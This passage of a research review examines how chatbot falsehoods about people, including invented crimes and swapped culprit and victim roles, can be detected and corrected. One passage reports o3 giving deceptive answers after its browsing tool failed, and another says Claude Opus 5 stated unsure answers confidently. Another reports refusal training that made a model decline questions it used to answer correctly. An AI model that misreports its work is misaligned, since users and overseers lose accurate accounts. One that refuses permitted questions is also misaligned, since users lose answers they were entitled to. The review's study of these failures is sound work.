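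In a test on prepared data, the probe that judges claims had an AUROC of 0.94. In live use, 85 percent of the system's warnings were right, but it caught only 56 percent of the false claims. The model corrected 22 percent of the caught claims, withdrew 36 percent, and handled the other 42 percent badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the system may partly be tuned to Gemini's judgments, although the researchers also checked its labels by hand.

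Outsiders can't read the internal state of a commercial chatbot, so *Grounding Probes* (2026) feeds the chatbot's finished text to a separate open model and applies the probe to that model's internal state.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

Cheang and colleagues tested detectors separately on unassociated errors, in which a model guesses with little use of the person's name, and on associated errors, which draw on something it has learned about the person. Each test set contained equal numbers of errors and correct answers. These are the AUROC scores for LLaMA-3-8B:

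| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Internal state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five detectors did well on unassociated errors, but two were no better than guessing on associated ones. Part of this difference follows from the design, since the researchers had sorted the errors by how much blocking attention to the name changed the model's output. But they found the same pattern when they directly altered the internal states at the name and at the last token, and in both places associated errors closely resembled correct answers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that these signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the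 result is true.

Page views (last row) contain no information about the answer itself, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. A detector can therefore score well on a mixture of famous and obscure people just by distinguishing the obscure ones from the famous ones. This would be little help in deciding which of several statements about the same obscure person is false.

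The researchers then trained LLaMA to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. They trained it on 1,000 errors of one kind, replacing each wrong answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged. The table shows how often the model refused new questions.

| Errors used in training | Refused: unassociated errors | Refused: associated errors | Refused: correct answers |
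|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | not stated |

Even when trained on associated errors, the model learned to refuse only a third of new ones. Training on unassociated errors worked much better but also made the model refuse nearly 30 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

If these results carry over to chatbots and to claims about crimes, refusal training should help people like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the victim of a fabrication, more than people like Brian Hood, the victim of a role inversion.

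### Would a model repeat a role inversion?

An invented life story should change from sample to sample, because many stories are about equally likely when a model has learned nothing about a name. Holmen's earlier searches reportedly produced several different false stories, which is consistent with this. But a model might still fall back on the same common name or occupation every time.

A role inversion may be more stable across repeated answers. In a bribery case, a model that defaults to the usual role, "offender", may give it a high probability every time. If that probability is 95 percent, five sampled answers would all contain the false role 77 percent of the time. If it is two thirds, they would all contain it 13 percent of the time, and comparing the answers would usually reveal the disagreement.

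No published study appears to have measured whether role inversions repeat across samples, so the claim that they do is an inference. In the closest direct test, Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers per question and used their consistency to detect errors. For LLaMA, the AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones. Associated errors were much harder to distinguish from correct answers by consistency, but 0.62 is still better than chance, so some of them must have varied between samples.

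*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence that strong associations produce errors that are hard to detect. The researchers trained small models on biographies of invented people and controlled how often a surname determined a detail such as the birthplace. Some detectors could tell the models' errors from correct answers when surnames determined nothing, but most failed when surnames determined the detail 90 percent of the time. The models also became less likely to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, even after being trained to give that answer, and larger models were no better.

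The researchers found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-5 and three other models SimpleQA questions ten times each. Answers were more consistent when the names in the question and the answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles, relative to how often they appeared at all. The researchers also tested detectors on two of the open models, and most did barely better than chance on the questions whose names were most strongly linked. However, an association between two names does not show what role a person played in an event.

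By contrast, *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) found that false answers varied more in meaning than correct ones, even though the models could produce the correct answer. The study collected 150 answers to each of 200 questions about recurring events from ten small models. The result suggests that having learned a fact does not by itself make errors repetitive. However, the study kept only questions that a model had answered correctly several times, which excludes any error the model repeated in every sample.

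The real cases are inconclusive. James Keene alleges that Google's false claim about a life sentence reappeared a year later, but search summaries can also repeat an error because they retrieve the same pages.

### Catching an error that never changes

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low scores follow almost by definition, because the researchers selected the errors for their consistency. The probe results are more informative. Probes also did worse on the consistent errors, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 instead of 0.86 to 0.96, even when training and test questions came from the same collection.

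Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many, or slightly more, that repeated across answers. If this continues, comparing a model's answers with each other will catch a smaller share of its errors as models improve.

A second model can help detect these errors, because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model, the AUROC for repeated errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. Robby Starbuck alleges that ChatGPT and Grok identified a claim by Meta's chatbot as false, which, if true, would be a real example of such a check. But two models trained on the same articles about a bribery case might give a whistleblower the same wrong role, and Tan and colleagues didn't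 test this.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead look for the word that misled the model. One of their questions asks for a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars, with Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as the options. The model wrongly chooses Clapton, perhaps because it links him more strongly to the record label. Their detector finds the keyword that most affects the choice, removes it and asks again. This often shifts support to the other candidate if the first answer was wrong, but usually just makes the model less certain if it was right.

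The detector reached an AUROC of 0.91 on Scientist QA questions for which the model had the necessary facts. This is promising for detecting role inversions, which may also come from a misleading association. But the method needs two candidate answers to compare and a keyword to remove. In "Who is Brian Hood?", the misleading link probably starts from the name, and removing the name would leave no question to answer. Tong and colleagues also expect the method to help less when the model has learned something false or lacks the fact.

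Rephrasing the question is a simpler check. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when the user rewords the question from errors that recur whatever the wording. It is unknown whether role inversions usually disappear or recur.

### How many warnings are right?

Suppose that a chatbot makes 1,000 claims about people and 2 percent of them are false. A detector catches 80 percent of the false claims and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the true ones:

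- Of the 20 false claims, it flags 16 and misses 4.
- Of the 980 true claims, it wrongly flags 98.
- Only 16 of its 114 warnings, or 14 percent, are right.

This hypothetical detector is slightly better than the stronger probe by Obeso and colleagues, which caught 72 percent at the same false-alarm rate. For half of the hypothetical detector's warnings to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent.

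The same detector behaves very differently when false claims are more common, as they may be for little-known people:

| Share of claims that are false | Warnings that are right | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 60% | 92% | 25% |

If 60 percent of the claims about a private person are false, nearly all the claims the check flags are false, but so are a quarter of the claims that pass. An employer who assumed that unflagged claims were confirmed would often be misled.

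The problem also appears in real tests. *Grounding Probes* reports F1 scores, which combine the share of warnings that are right with the share of errors caught. The score was 0.76 for the whole test but 0.40 for two models that made errors in only about 10 percent of their outputs.

Warnings are less reliable when the errors are associated errors. At one setting, the LLaMA detector by Cheang and colleagues caught 60 percent of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32 percent of correct answers. If 2 percent of claims were false, all of them associated errors, only about 4 percent of its warnings would be right. Deleting every flagged claim would then remove about 26 true claims for each false one, so it would make more sense to check flagged claims against a source.

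## Can checking against sources catch what the model gets wrong?

Checking an answer against sources can catch errors that a model repeats every time, which would be missed by comparing its answers with each other. When OpenAI let its models browse the web, false claims in biographies of notable people fell by roughly three quarters. Source checks are weaker for private people, because failing to find a source for a claim about them proves little. Swaps of culprit and victim are also hard to catch, because the search still finds pages about the right person and the right crime.

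### Checking two false claims about Tilda Marrowby

A source check splits an answer into separate claims, looks for evidence on each, and judges whether the evidence supports it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report, describes one version:

1. The model o3 lists every factual claim in the answer that is relevant to the question.
2. Software groups the claims into batches of ten.
3. A separate run of o3 receives each batch with the question and the answer, searches the web, and marks each claim as true, false or unsure.

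Suppose a chatbot correctly calls Tilda Marrowby the harbour office's bookkeeper but falsely adds that she went to prison for tax fraud and stole money from the office.

| Claim | What the search finds | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She kept the harbour office's books (true) | Two newspaper articles that call her the bookkeeper | True |
| She went to prison for tax fraud (false) | Nothing about tax fraud | Unsure |
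| She stole money from the office (false) | The same two articles, which report the theft and name her | False, because the articles say she reported the theft |

The search finds no source for the fabricated claim about tax fraud, but it would also find none for many true statements about a private person. For example, if 40 of 100 claims about private people are true, and the search finds sources for 10 of those and for none of the 60 false claims, then 90 claims have no source, and a third of those are true.

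Failing to find a source is stronger evidence against a claimed prison sentence than against a claimed hobby or former job, because a prison sentence is more likely to leave a public record. A chatbot can also leave out an accusation without proof that it is false. Removing every unsourced accusation would lose some true ones, but it would have stopped the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

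That rule might not stop the role inversion. The articles mention Marrowby, the harbour office and the theft, so a checker that mostly matches words would find strong support for the false claim. A better checker has to identify who took the money according to the article, which requires the same ability to read roles that sometimes fails when models summarise a text.

Checking each claim also misses omissions. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) measures both the precision of officials' biographies, which is the share of a biography's claims that archived sources support, and their recall, which is the share of all supported claims that the biography includes. If the sources support five claims about Marrowby and an answer gives three of them, its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 60 percent, and one of the missing claims could be that she told the police.

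### Which errors do checkers miss?

*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find different kinds of errors when given the right document. The researchers produced accurate summaries of news and encyclopedia articles, then had language models plant one kind of error in each copy. The table shows how many summaries two OpenAI models passed as error-free after seeing one worked example.

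| Planted error | Summaries | Passed by GPT-4o | Passed by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added facts that are not in the article | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong relation, or a forecast stated as fact | 85 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong circumstances, such as a date or number | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong pronoun, or two sentences merged into one | 64 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong or oversimplified person or thing | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Reversed order or cause of events | 30 | 18 | 11 |
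| None | 252 | 231 | 220 |

Neither model passed any summary with added facts, the error closest to fabrication. But the models were given the article, whereas a checker looking into a private person may not find one.

Merged sentences are the closest of these categories to role inversion, though not an exact match. In these, the researchers gave one subject the actions of two. For example, "Marrowby told the police. The manager faced charges" could become the false statement "Marrowby told the police and faced charges." Both models caught most of these errors.

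They did much worse when events were in the wrong order, which can also make an innocent person look guilty. An article might state that the police searched the office after Marrowby reported the theft. If a summary puts her report after the search, she may look like a thief trying to deflect suspicion. GPT-4o flagged 12 of the 30 summaries with reversed events, but misidentified the type of error each time.

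Training helps, at least on errors like those in the training data. After Bai and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on similar examples, it wrongly accepted only one of the 30 reversed summaries. When a different language model planted the errors, however, the trained checker correctly identified only 38 percent of the wrong people and things, compared with 90 percent before. That category has only 21 summaries, so both percentages are rough.

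Most checkers are less reliable when they have to rely on memory. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, gave 14 models short factual texts, some with planted errors. Models could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so guessing would score about 50 percent. On the English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85 percent, GPT-5.4 scored 71 percent, and most others scored between 50 and 70 percent. The planted errors included facts moved from one person or thing to another, but there are no separate scores for these.

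The researchers also produced encyclopedia-style descriptions of people, places and other things that don't exist, 500 in English and 500 in Chinese. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3 Flash accepted any of the English ones as true. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93 percent and called the other 7 percent false, while Gemini 3 Flash answered "uncertain" for 12 percent and called 88 percent false.

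Gemini 3 Flash was right more often, since everything in this part of the test was invented. But the test included no equally obscure real people. A model that assumes an unfamiliar name is invented might reject a true description of Marrowby, so "uncertain" is the better answer when a checker has no evidence.

Web search results improved the average performance of five open models, generally by more than reasoning before answering did. But the search results were sometimes incomplete or about the wrong subject, and weaker models had trouble using them.

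### Biographies with and without browsing

OpenAI used its source check to grade biographies written from the prompts in FActScore, the test by Min and colleagues. Two charts in OpenAI's system card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the share of claims that were false.

| Model | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
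| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

Browsing removed between 73 and 86 percent of the errors. The newer models also made fewer errors without browsing, and gpt-5-thinking made fewer from memory than o3 did with web access.

These results cover notable people, who have plenty of web pages about them. A model that searches for Marrowby will find two articles at most, and so will the checker that grades its answer. The figures also don't show how often a model declined to state a fact.

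The grading is imperfect. OpenAI compared a similar automated grader with human checkers, who agreed with it on 75 percent of claims. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the humans did.

Error rates were higher on prompts resembling real conversations, which cover far more than biographies. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5 percent of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, and 4.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error. For o3, these figures were 12.7 and 22 percent.

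Newer models do not always make fewer errors from memory. Anthropic found that when answering questions without looking anything up, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The company also reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Checking sources would help such a model more, but if it searches only when it seems unsure, it may skip the search when checking would help most.

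### When retrieval adds an error

A search for a person's name can return pages about someone else, as probably happened when a Google summary falsely described the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. If a checker searches for the same name, it may find the same page and approve the false claim.

Chiang and Lee found that biographies that mix up people with the same name look more accurate when a page about any of those people counts as support. A checker that accepts any page with a matching name would therefore approve many statements that are true only of someone else with that name.

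To avoid this, the checker has to identify which person each page describes before it checks the claim. It could use details such as an employer, a town or a date of birth. The harbour office would distinguish Marrowby the bookkeeper from the botanist. If a page gives only a name, the checker should leave the claim unconfirmed.

Finding the right page doesn't help if the model misreads it. Qiu and colleagues tested whether models could catch such mistakes in records of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as web search. In some records, they changed the agent's interpretation of a tool's result but not the result itself. On average, models flagged 84 percent of these records as wrong. But they also raised many false alarms, and the best model judged only 72 percent of all the English records correctly.

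Sometimes retrieval fails completely and the model invents what it should have found. OpenAI tested for this by disabling its models' browsing tools or making the tools return errors. o3 gave deceptive responses in 61 percent of these tests, compared with 11 percent for gpt-5-thinking. ChatGPT made a similar error in 2023, when it had only the web address of a lawsuit and falsely named Mark Walters as the defendant. A product should show users whether a search succeeded, because an answer written after a failed search can look like one based on a source.

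### Do readers notice?

A false accusation is probably more convincing when the details around it are true, such as Holmen's home town and number of children. Two studies of readers suggest why such errors are easy to miss, although neither included accusations against real people.

*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people while they read AI-generated text. Their brain responses to false and true words differed only when they recognised the false ones as false. When they missed an error, the recordings showed no sign that they had noticed it unconsciously.

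The researchers suggest that readers detect false content by comparing it with what they remember. If so, Marrowby's friends might notice a false claim about her at once. But people who have never heard of her, such as a landlord, would have nothing to compare it with, and they are the most likely to act on it.

Search results can provide some of the missing knowledge. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants who saw search results alongside a model's answers detected false content better than those who did not. Participants also rated the model lower once they learned its answers were inaccurate. This gives companies a reason not to help users find errors, since doing so may make their own products look worse.

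Those participants had no personal reason to find the right answer. A landlord choosing a tenant has more reason to check, but may still stop after seeing that a linked article mentions the applicant's name and a crime.

### Corrections from someone who knows the facts

Marrowby herself could spot the error immediately and tell the chatbot. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much such corrections help. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve each answer with and without a simulated user's correction.

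| Planted error | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect reversed | 86.6% | 97.2% |
| Crucial detail left out | 85.0% | 94.9% |
| Person, thing or number swapped | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| Logic reversed | 88.5% | 95.5% |

Swaps were about as easy to fix as omissions. But they were the hardest to fix in a smaller test, with about 100 questions per type, where the feedback named the problem without giving the solution. That feedback raised their success rate from 75.0 to 84.4 percent. Many of the swaps involved software libraries or variables, so this is weak evidence about people's names.

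A second model may not pick out a successful correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected 205 pairs of answers in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that version in 55 percent of the pairs. When the feedback came from real conversations, it chose the corrected version in 34 percent. Human and automated judgements of whether those errors had been fixed agreed only weakly, however. The researchers attribute the model's choices partly to a preference for better style.

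If a company used a model to judge whether an answer had improved after a complaint about a false claim, the model might rate a well-written false biography above a plain correct one. Evidence from the person who complained, such as a court judgment, should count for more than the model's rating.

The researchers also did not retrain the model, so each correction in this study applied only to the answer being revised. If Marrowby corrected a chatbot in one conversation, the next user could still get the same false claim.

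### Refusals, name blocks and corrections after complaints

Companies can try to prevent such errors by having a chatbot decline questions about private people. This should work well against fabrications, since the model has little true information about these people to withhold. But it also prevents harmless uses, such as checking whether Marrowby worked at the harbour office.

The model must also recognise which people are private and when it lacks an answer. The refusal training that Cheang and colleagues tried also led a small model to give many fewer correct answers. Apertus refused less reliably when a private person's name resembled a public figure's. On a test of questions a model should not answer, such as those with false premises or missing details, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53 percent and o3 on 44 percent.

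A name block is a cruder measure, in which software stops any answer that contains a particular name. It could stop false claims about Marrowby regardless of what the model had learned, but it has obvious gaps and costs:

- It would also block answers about the botanist with the same name.
- A misspelling, or a question about "the bookkeeper at the harbour office", could get around it.
- It would hide the true statement that she reported the theft.

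A fixed reply that explains the error, like the one Microsoft set for Martin Bernklau, avoids the last problem. But someone has to write and maintain each reply, and it may draw attention to an accusation the user had never heard of.

A company can also correct an answer after a complaint, but the error may return in another form. Jeffery Battle and James Keene both allege that false claims about them reappeared. After Google changed the results for MacIsaac's name, a more specific search still produced the false claim about him.

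The most likely reason is that these fixes changed an answer or a set of search results without removing the cause of the error. A search system that can't tell two men apart will confuse them again when a user words the query differently. Replacing the model or adding retrieval can have a broader effect, and ChatGPT's false claims about Brian Hood and Holmen disappeared after such changes. But neither change was aimed at those claims, and each could have introduced errors about other people.

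These cases are too few to show how often corrections last. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents of all kinds and classified the reported responses, from restrictions and lawsuits to denials. Each entry relies on one media article, and the researchers did not check whether companies had carried out the responses or whether the problem came back. A company's announcement that it has fixed an error is therefore weak evidence that the error is gone, especially if nobody has asked the question again in different words.
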